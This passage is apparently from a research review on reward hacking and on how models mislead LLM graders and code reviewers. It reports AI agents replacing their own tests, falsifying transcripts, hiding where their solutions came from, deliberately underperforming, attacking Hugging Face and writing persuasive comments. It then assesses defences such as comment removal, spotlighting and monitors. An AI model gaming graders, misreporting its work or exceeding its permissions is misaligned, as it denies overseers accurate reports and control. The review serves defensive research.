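The experiment closest to a test of learned comments is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with the same kind of flaw as in *Steering RL Training*, which let the model's code replace its own test. They did not tell the model about the flaw or train it on examples, but it learned to cheat in every run that had no countermeasure.

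They then added an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, to check each answer for signs of cheating. Flagged answers earned a smaller reward. The judge's prompt described the task and cheating in general, but did not mention this flaw. The model still learned to cheat in most runs. The table compares its cheating answers with those from runs without a judge.

| Feature of the cheating answers | Without a judge | With a judge |
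|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
| Code that prints labelled test cases | 5% | 21% |
| Code that calls the tests on explicit examples | 4% | 11% |
| Code that prints a message saying all tests passed | 0% | 2% |
| Average share of the answer that is prose | 10% | 22% |
| Average share of the code that is comments | 33% | 26% |

Explanations and printed test cases became far more common when the judge could reduce the reward. The judge was also slightly worse at catching cheating answers with these features. The researchers describe the explanations as potentially unfaithful, since they can make code that replaces its own test look like an ordinary solution. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that a model learned, unprompted, to produce persuasive text while writing code.

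However, the associations with the judge's mistakes are weak. For explanations after the code, the correlation with the judge's accuracy is −0.03. Wong and colleagues searched the answers for features associated with mistakes, but these can accompany an exploit without causing it. Comparing the judge's decisions on the same answers with and without the explanation would give better evidence.

A second result is stronger evidence that the model learned to exploit the judge in some way. Some judges were simulated by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, which made these judges 70% or 90% accurate. They prevented cheating at least as well as real judges whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes because they have no pattern. The real judges probably did worse because their mistakes were predictable.

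The learned behaviour also worked on other judges, so the model had found weaknesses that several LLMs share. In the three runs that the researchers checked, accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training.

Comments do not fit the same pattern. Cheating answers with more comments were harder for the judge to catch, and this correlation (−0.12) was stronger than the one for explanations. Yet the share of comments did not rise when the judge was present. Comments already made up a third of the code in cheating answers, so adding more may have brought little benefit. Their content could still have changed. When the researchers tried GLM 5.1 as the judge and let it reason first, it made more mistakes on answers whose comments justified replacing the test.

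Justifications can also spread when no grader reads them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with tests that a program could bypass. They had told the models about the bypasses in the prompt or in earlier training documents, so the cheating was not spontaneous. They then gave the cheating programs to other models as examples, passing each model's programs to the next in a chain.

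In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the programs' justifications for one method of cheating became more frequent and more persuasive, even though only the faulty tests decided which programs moved on and the models received no further training. An increase in persuasive text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to mislead a reader. The experiment by Wong and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because the runs without a judge used the same faulty tests and produced far fewer explanations.

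### Why learned comments might not have appeared

The experiments on code were not well suited to finding comments aimed at a grader. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the reward came mainly from tests and the judge only checked for cheating, so a comment claiming that the code was correct would have earned nothing by itself. Hu and colleagues also used tests for the reward, as did Wen and colleagues when they trained models on programming problems. The study that Fetanat replayed did use an LLM judge as the reward, but the replay doesn't cover comments.

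The runs may also have been too short. Each run by Wong and colleagues produced about 102,000 answers, and each run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* produced about 77,000. The Llama model that invented policies had written about 5.7 million by step 700, around the time its scores began to rise quickly. A misleading comment that a model wrote once in a million answers would have about a 10% chance of appearing during a run by Wong and colleagues, but would appear about six times by step 700 of the Llama run.

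Researchers could test this directly by training a model to write code with an LLM grader as its only reward. They would run execution tests on the same answers but leave the results out of the reward. At regular intervals, they would grade the same programs with and without their comments. If the comments raised the approval rate of wrong programs by a growing amount during training, the model would have learned to write comments that mislead its grader.

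## Do frontier models try to influence graders outside such experiments?

Frontier models do this at least sometimes. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test looked for ways to make cheating pass as legitimate work because they believed that a language model would read their transcripts, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. Most of the other evidence is milder: large models recognize when they are being graded and adjust their work to suit the grader, which isn't the same as deceiving it. Most of this evidence comes from models that developers built for other purposes, unlike the evidence from the controlled training runs.

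### Two copies with opposite beliefs

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does whatever scores well. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They call the tendency to act on such beliefs reward-seeking.

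The researchers had an LLM write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, about a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one of two equally good ways to build a list in Python. One is a single expression, called a comprehension, and the other is a loop that adds the items one by one. Other documents in the set described users who prefer the opposite style. The researchers trained one copy of a model on this set and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. The documents never described a model following either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

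The setup includes users because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume users like it too and adopt the style for them. The researchers saw this in early experiments. They also avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt, since a capable model may recognize that as a test.

The grader gap measures how far the model follows the grader:

grader gap = share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

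If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that follows the users instead has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each version. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

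### A gap that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three style choices, grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents gave conflicting preferences from two of those other sources, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general. The gap in the grader's favour grew clearly on short Python tasks, but results on longer programming exercises were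 mixed.

The choice between loops and comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

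| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify a log, the late checkpoint again responded far more to its beliefs about the grader than the early one did.

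Training that rewards cheating can widen the gap too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss model appears to have learned a broader habit of serving the grader as well as how to cheat by editing tests.

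The growth over ordinary training was seen in only a single run of a model now several generations old. The tasks were mostly short, and the researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results. A small gap in another model could therefore mean only that the documents hadn't worked.

### Following a grader and deceiving it

To mislead its grader, a model would have to make its work look better than it is. A large grader gap doesn't show that this has happened. When the model switches to comprehensions, the program contains exactly what the grader rewards, and nothing in it is false. In the promise test, the model deceives the supervisor to satisfy the grader.

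Reward-seeking gives a model a reason to try to influence its grader when it can't complete a task honestly. Researchers could adapt the same method to test whether models do this. One copy of a model would learn that its grader relies on comments, and the other that its grader ignores them. Both copies would then attempt problems that are too hard for them. If the first copy wrote more false claims of correctness, its beliefs about the grader would be the likely cause.

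A model can also cheat without any belief about its grader. The researchers' summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped.

### Reasoning about graders

Models sometimes discuss graders in their written reasoning even when nobody has trained them on documents about one. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common during the same o3 run, on tests of ability as well as tests of honesty and other safe behaviour. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased on a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant.

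In one case from the test about falsifying a log, the model guessed that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". So a model can suspect that an LLM is grading it and consider what that grader might look for, even if nobody has mentioned an LLM grader.

The o3 checkpoints also acted on such reasoning. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In another, the model found a grading script in its working environment and added unrelated code because the script checked for it. The code served only to raise the score, much like a misleading comment, but it had to satisfy a fixed rule rather than persuade a reader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the checkpoints' final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

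Written metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. But a model can reason about graders without writing it down. On the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and falsification also became rare. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had changed its reasons for behaving well or had only stopped mentioning them.

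Current models also differ greatly in how often they cheat for a score. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the AI security company Gray Swan, in which reward hacking rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both at 4.1%. These rates aren't specific to LLM graders, so they don't show how often a model would try to mislead one.

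### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for awareness of graders in a model's internal activity, which can reveal reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes tests on coding exercises from training. The tests used a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions. The tool sometimes invents things, so Anthropic compared its results with those of a second method, which broadly agreed.

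Most of the relevant descriptions suggested only that the model expected a grade. Some suggested that it was considering how the grader would interpret its actions, which Anthropic calls exploitative awareness. This appeared almost entirely in exercises that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for "grader hacking", or exploiting a model-based grader to get a higher reward. Both kinds of awareness grew during training, but exploitative awareness grew less.

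Anthropic then suppressed the internal activity associated with graders. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, point out its own good conduct, or say that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell. The solutions seemed to change little, although Anthropic didn't measure this.

These results suggest that ordinary training of a frontier model can reinforce text that presents the model's work favourably to a model grader. This text resembles persuasive comments, but it may be true. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the grader scored the same code higher with these statements than without them, so it's unclear whether the statements themselves caused the extra reward.

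Anthropic found little awareness of graders when its staff used the model for real work, and it had no reason to think the effect had seriously harmed the model's alignment. Anthropic ran the grader tests on a version that differs from the released model in important ways.

Some cases come closer to deception. In one, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and used it. The task didn't forbid this, but the agent didn't mention it in its final report. The translated activity suggested that the agent was trying to make its choice look like good engineering. Anthropic also lists a case in which Claude tried to claim that its code came from a human, to avoid a second review.

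Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a case in which the model covered up its access to the correct answers. According to Højmark and colleagues, it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious if anyone checked. These are attempts to hide where work came from rather than to instruct a grader.

### A grader that didn't exist

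The clearest attempt to deceive a model grader came during OpenAI's tests on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts from the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

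OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks because the specified vulnerability couldn't be exploited. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks.

The agents had also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the strings. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together to find ways to make an illegitimate solution look legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done, though the investigators found only small tests of this. About 700 agents also joined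 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The strings alone would have earned full marks, because OpenAI had not implemented the check. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever the agents reasoned about tampering, they considered how to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The agents wrote down what they wanted the grader to believe, which is unusually direct evidence of intent. They tried to falsify the evidence the grader would judge rather than give the grader orders. A faked record of an attack most resembles the fabricated tool output that Wu and Nita-Rotaru list among persuasive comments.

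But these figures don't show how often a frontier model would behave this way. The transcripts come mainly from agents that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. Those agents assigned each other work and sometimes pressured each other, so their decisions weren't independent. Many also had no honest way to succeed. A large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the agents ended them, so it isn't known what those agents would have submitted.

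### The reviewer that adopted the agents' perspective

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding commit message. The model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked for a follow-up review, the model suggested that the first account might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the pull request.

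The investigators did not notice the model lying. They warn that its summaries may have made the agents' behaviour look better than it was, which is the same kind of error as a false approval. In the experiments by Mitropoulos and colleagues, reviewers also adopted the pull request author's argument, but there an attacker had written it to persuade them.

A commenter on an online forum has suggested that the agents here likewise learned to write transcripts that manipulate any model reading them, and that these transcripts fooled the analyst. Some of the agents themselves ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could have tested such text on a model like the one they expected to grade them. This hypothesis is unproven. Another commenter replied that the agents could not have hacked a grader that didn't exist, but the agents believed it existed and might have written for it anyway.

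The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, which counts against the hypothesis because a grader with the full transcript could have read that too. A simpler explanation is that a model reading a very long account from one agent's point of view tends to accept it. Researchers could test this by having GPT-5.6 Sol review equally long transcripts of misconduct by agents that had no reason to expect a grader. If it sided with those agents just as often, deliberate manipulation would not be needed to explain what the investigators saw.

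## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Removing misleading text, or checking the code without reading that text, works better than telling the reviewer to ignore it. But most experiments tested a defence only on finished text, which the attacker couldn't revise in response. Gong and colleagues let the attacker keep revising against each defence, and Wu and Nita-Rotaru did so for three of their four defences. In those two studies, only one combination of defence and reviewer stopped every attack.

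### Removing comments

A parser reads a program according to the grammar of its language, so it can tell a comment from a string that contains a comment symbol. In this Python line, only the second hash sign starts a comment.

```python
page = "guide.html#install"  # opens the installation steps
```

A tool can remove comments from Python code by parsing the program into a tree, which leaves the comments out, and then printing the code back from that tree. Deleting everything after the first hash sign would break the program. Docstrings survive parsing because Python treats them as strings, so the tool has to delete them separately. A few comments also have a function. In Go, for example, a comment at the top of a file can decide whether the compiler includes that file.

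Ordinary strings, names and code that never runs remain. Sahoo and colleagues put instructions in names and in strings that the program never reaches. Replacing the names may not help, because Moon and colleagues found that long, meaningless names alone increased false approvals.

Thornton tested comment removal and three other defences on the short vulnerable programs from the main experiment, in 4,646 further reviews by four commercial models. In the two-pass defence, the model reviewed the code with and without comments, and a flaw found in either pass counted. Another defence used about 30 text patterns to spot odd comments and warned the model about them. The last gave the model static analysis findings, which it had to check.

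The table gives detection rates for three of the models. The last column counts flaws that the four models missed without a defence but found with one.

| Defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek Chat | All four models | Earlier misses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 94.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% | 92.5% | – |
| None, same mix of programs (estimate) | 95.5% | 94.4% | 92.4% | – | – |
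| Comments removed | 96.9% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 17 of 57 |
| Two passes | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 20 of 57 |
| Odd comments flagged | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.8% | 95.1% | 0 of 57 |
| Static analysis findings added | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 27 of 57 |

The second row is needed because the reported baseline covers each program only once, with a false clearance. The defence trials include about 290 reviews per model and defence, a number consistent with two versions of all 100 programs plus the three elaborate versions of the first 30, which were easier. The models would have found more flaws on that mix even with no defence, so the real gains are probably smaller than the reported ones.

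Thornton concludes that removing comments hurts weaker models, based mainly on a fall in DeepSeek Chat's rate from 93% to 89%. But the model also scored 89% on uncommented programs in the main experiment, where the difference was not significant. The defence trials didn't include the much weaker open models. When Jiang and colleagues removed honest comments from contest solutions, graders' accuracy fell by one point on average. Removing comments therefore seems to do little harm on short programs, though it could do more in a large project where comments explain code the reviewer can't see.

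The recovery counts are also hard to interpret. The reported detection rates imply fewer than 30 misses for these four models on the 100 programs with false clearances, so it isn't clear what the 57 cover. A second review of the same text would find some missed flaws by chance, and Thornton doesn't report a comparison with one.

### Removing the pull request text

An operator can also hide the description and commit message from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the pull requests that their attacker had refined until a reviewer approved them. The table shows how many the reviewers still failed to reject.

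| Text removed | Claude Code | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Description and comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
| Neutral text, for comparison | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

Removing the description was enough in most of the Claude Code cases. The argument could still reach CodeRabbit through the commit message or the comments, so removing only the description may help little there.

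The attacker in the redaction test had no chance to respond. An author who knows that the reviewer sees only code can revise the code instead, as in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. The test also included no honest pull requests, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer would misunderstand a good change without its explanation.

### Filtering comments or reviewing the code first

Wu and Nita-Rotaru looked for ways to keep useful comments. They tested four defences on the detectors that their adapted comments had beaten:

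- **Warning:** the prompt tells the detector to trust no comment that it can't verify from the code.
- **Code first:** the detector reaches a verdict from the code alone, then may change it only if it finds a real mistake. Both steps take place in one prompt that includes the comments.
- **Separate review:** a separate call analyses the code without comments, and the detector receives that analysis before it reads the comments.
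- **Filter:** another model deletes every comment that the visible code can't confirm.

The table shows the percentage of correct detections that the attacker overturned. For the filter, it shows how often finished comments still succeeded.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Warning | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
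| Code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Separate review | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter (finished comments only) | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Separate review stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but almost none on VulTrial. VulTrial's agents debate, so later agents could argue that the first analysis was mistaken. Vul-RAG looks up past vulnerabilities again after the separate review, and the results can also change the verdict. A clean first analysis therefore helps only if comments can't overturn it in later steps.

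The filter has the lowest rates, but its test was easier. The attacker could adapt to each of the other defences for five rounds, whereas the filter faced comments written before it existed. The attacker also had ten styles of comment to choose from. If each had an independent 2.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 22% of the time.

The filter also deletes accurate comments about code the detector can't see, such as a note that callers pass only positive numbers. Wu and Nita-Rotaru don't report how often this happened or whether it caused false alarms.

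### Warnings and delimiters

A warning adds almost no overhead, but it barely helped three of the four detectors. They often cited the rule that comments are untrusted and then repeated the comment's claim as fact. CodeCrash (Lam et al.) similarly found that telling models to ignore comments hardly helped unless the models also reasoned step by step.

Thornton's results look better. When a comment falsely cleared the code, the model newly missed 14 flaws with the standard prompt, 4 with a prompt that called all comments untrusted, and 10 with a prompt that required it to trace data through the program in fixed steps. Thornton doesn't give the matching numbers of newly found flaws for the last two prompts, and some of the 14 misses with the standard prompt were probably due to chance. The comments also weren't adapted to the defences, so the result doesn't show how well the warning would work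 against an author who adapts.

A warning can fail in training too, as it did for the judges that Liu and colleagues used. Judges that scored without reasoning also failed to train good policies when given detailed marking criteria written by the large judge. Su saw no recurrence after changing the grading prompt, but the behaviour had been rare under the old one too.

Another approach is to put markers around untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. Microsoft calls this spotlighting. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft added it to some of the tools that let AI agents read its Azure DevOps service, but not to the one that returns pull request descriptions. The security company Manifold put an instruction in one of these descriptions, hidden from anyone viewing the web page. A reviewer's coding agent followed it, read a confidential page from another project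 and posted the contents where the attacker could see them.

That attack used an unmarked description, so it doesn't test how well the markers work. It does show that an operator has to mark the author's text on every route to the model. Even perfect marking would only establish who wrote a claim, so a grader would still have to decide whether it is true.

### Static analysis, syntax checks and tests

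Static analysis had the best results in Thornton's trials and needed only one model call per review. However, it had an unusual advantage, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that it could detect all 100 flaws. A reviewer that repeated every warning would therefore have scored 100%.

Thornton's keyword scoring may also have raised the 96.9% figure. It looked for words that the static analysis findings had already put in the prompt, so a reviewer that repeated a warning only to dismiss it could still have received credit. The figure is therefore weak evidence about flaws that static analysis misses, which are the ones a team most needs another reviewer to catch.

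A tool also has to examine the parsed code, not just its text. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a case in which CodeRabbit searched a file for a call to the function that makes user input safe to display. The attacker had written such a call in a comment. The search matched the comment, and CodeRabbit approved the change even though the program never called the function.

Execution tests avoid this problem, but *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) describes several limits on their use as a training reward. Most real code depends on other software and won't run alone. Models can write tests, but the usual methods check the tests and the generated code against each other, so both can share a mistake. Ordinary tests also give little information about security or readability. Static analysis covers some of this, but it misses flaws that depend on how the program runs or on code elsewhere.

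A syntax check needs no tests and never runs the program. It only asks whether a parser can read the code. Fetanat added one to the judge in the replay of models trained on Python problems, and measured the effect with Pass@128. This is the estimated chance that at least one of 128 attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems. For *n* answers to a problem, of which *c* succeed, the estimate for *k* attempts is:

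Pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Fetanat had exactly 128 answers per problem, so Pass@128 is the share of problems with at least one success.

| Model | Judge | Judge and syntax check | Execution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 97.15% | 97.15% | 44.18% |
| Test-trained | 95.25% | 66.27% | 30.17% |
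| Judge-trained | 96.44% | 66.51% | 28.27% |

The syntax check removed nearly a third of the judge-trained model's apparent successes and none of the original model's. None of the 70,239 unparseable answers passed the tests, so the check rejected no working programs. However, it would not catch a wrong program with valid syntax and a false comment. The remaining gap between 66.51% and 28.27% includes such programs, and also answers that failed only because the problem didn't give the function name the tests required.

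Pass@128 can fail to reveal a weak judge. A judge with an independent 5% chance of approving each wrong answer would approve at least one of 128 wrong answers 99.9% of the time. In another test, Fetanat added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of the original model's answers. The judge's Pass@32 changed by at most 0.24 points, while the share of answers that parsed fell to as low as 39.9%.

### Several graders, or a better-trained one

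Adding a second model as a grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes five runs in which Gemma-3-12B trained on mathematics problems using its own verdicts as the reward. In three runs, its approval rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, regraded two of these runs, and its false approval rate also rose, from 34.5% to more than 61%.

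False approvals stayed much lower, near 0.5%, when Qwen3-4B solved each problem before seeing the policy's answer and then compared the two. The policy's accuracy still didn't clearly improve. Comparing answers is harder with code, because two correct programs can look completely different. A reviewer would have to run both on the same inputs, which requires much of the same setup as an execution test.

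Operators can also train the grader itself. Thornton cites SecAlign, which trains models to resist embedded instructions, and says it can reduce the success rate of these attacks to about 0% without making the model less useful. Persuasive comments are harder to train against because many similar comments are true. Training examples would have to include both true and false versions, or the grader might learn to reject any code with a reassuring comment. Paul and colleagues instead trained graders on more than 350,000 pairs of better and worse code. This could help indirectly, since a grader that can find the bug has less need to rely on the comment.

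### Stricter review against an author who adapts

Gong and colleagues tested five defences by repeating the 33 code-revision attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 5. The attacker again had five attempts and saw the full reviews. The table shows how many attacks each reviewer had stopped after the first and fifth attempts, and the total cost of the reviews.

| Reviewer | Stopped after one attempt | Stopped after five | Cost |
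|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 23 | 0 | $12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same instructions | 26 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis required | 22 | 20 | $50 |
| Whole change checked again each time | 28 | 22 | $53 |
| Underlying cause checked | 26 | 23 | $52 |
| Working exploit supplied | 30 | 29 | $73 |

Every row except Fable uses Claude Sonnet 5. Checking the underlying cause worked best among the methods available to an ordinary reviewer. With this method, the reviewer checks whether a revision prevents the harm itself or only fixes the last complaint. In one case, the reviewer timed the revised code on a crafted input and rejected it because it was still slow. In another, the reviewer looked for the wrong kind of harm and approved code that still crashed.

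The last reviewer received a working exploit, which a real reviewer would seldom have, and still approved four vulnerable changes. One of these changes protected only web addresses that began with HTTP. The reviewer noticed that other kinds of address had the same problem but approved the change anyway.

These results probably overstate the benefit of the defences. The default reviewer stopped none of the attacks only because the researchers had selected the ones that beat it. Some of those attacks would probably have failed if repeated against the same reviewer. The attacker failed on 16 of the same 33 vulnerabilities when Gong and colleagues also let it reply to reviews, and on 9 when they let it edit the description instead. A fair baseline would repeat the attacks against the default reviewer. The defences also need testing on the other 126 vulnerabilities, where a stricter reviewer might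 make new mistakes.

The stricter reviews cost four to eight times as much as the default, but still only about $1.50 to $3 per attack. All six reviewers approved all 33 genuine fixes, although with a sample this small, the false rejection rate could still be as high as about 9%. The five defences stopped different attacks, and at least one of them stopped each of the 33 attacks, which suggests that combining different kinds of checks would work better than using any single one.

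A project can also limit the feedback that code authors receive. Gong and colleagues recommend giving full feedback on ordinary problems, but no location or explanation once a security problem appears. That would make the code-revision attack less effective, but it would also make it harder for honest authors to fix their patches, and an attacker who can run a private copy of the reviewer would still see the full feedback.

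A project could also limit each author to two attempts. In the same experiments, this would have cut the code-revision attack's successes from 33 to 22, unless the author opened a new account or practised in private. Another option is to require a second approval from a fresh review. When Alexopoulos and colleagues had the approved pull requests reviewed again, Claude Code approved them 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. A second review would therefore have stopped about a quarter to a third of these attacks, at twice the price, though an attacker could practise against that rule too.

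### Protecting a training run

In training, the policy adapts automatically, so developers need to know which grader mistakes it could find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes one way to find out before training starts, which is to give the grader worthless answers under exactly the settings that training will use and count how many it accepts. If the policy writes one kind of worthless answer 4% of the time and the grader accepts 10% of those, training on 256 answers per step rewards about one worthless answer per step, or about 300 over 300 steps. In an earlier experiment, a similar number was enough for a policy to learn an exploit.

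For one grader, the researchers calculated fewer than 0.17 rewarded answers per step for two kinds of text, so they decided not to train against it. That saved computing time but left the grader's safety untested. Such an audit covers only the tricks its designers think of, and few people would have thought of an invented policy that forbids essays.

Developers therefore also need checks during training. A second grader that doesn't supply the reward can reveal a problem, but in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the large judge in that role gave the deceptive answers high scores. Execution tests are a better check where they exist. A developer could run them on 400 approved answers at regular intervals. A rise in the share of wrong answers from 10% to 15% would be about two standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. The tests would have to stay out of the reward, or the policy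 could learn to exploit them too.

Once a monitor flags an answer, the developer can discard the answer or lower its reward. The December 2025 project in which Qwen3-4B learned to replace its own tests compared these two options, with three runs of each set-up. Without a countermeasure, the trained models cheated 79% of the time. The table counts the runs in which cheating spread to more than 20% of answers.

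| Monitor | Flagged answers penalized | Flagged answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated, with some errors | 1 | 1 |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | 0 | 1 |
| LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0 | 2 |

Penalties worked better because they discouraged cheating. Discarding an answer only stops training from reinforcing it, and training on the remaining answers can still spread related habits. Even with a perfect monitor, discarding left a cheating rate of 0.9%, compared with about zero for penalties. But penalties also apply to honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties.

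The LLM judge shows this trade-off most clearly. It flagged about 85% to 95% of the cheating answers but also many honest ones, and its accuracy during training was only about 50%. Using it as a penalty kept cheating under control, but the models learned much less about programming than they did with the probe or the perfect monitor.

Penalties failed in only one case, because the penalty was too small. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5 points and a passing answer earned 3.5. The monitor caught 90% of the cheating answers and cut their reward to 0.5, so cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, more than an honest failure. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged answers more.

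These monitors checked for code that replaced its tests, and none checked for comments written to mislead a grader. A developer can deal with comments more simply by removing them before passing the code to the grader. The comments then can't affect the score, so training doesn't directly reward false ones. It doesn't reward helpful ones either, so the developer would have to reward good documentation separately, with a grader that checks whether each comment matches the code.
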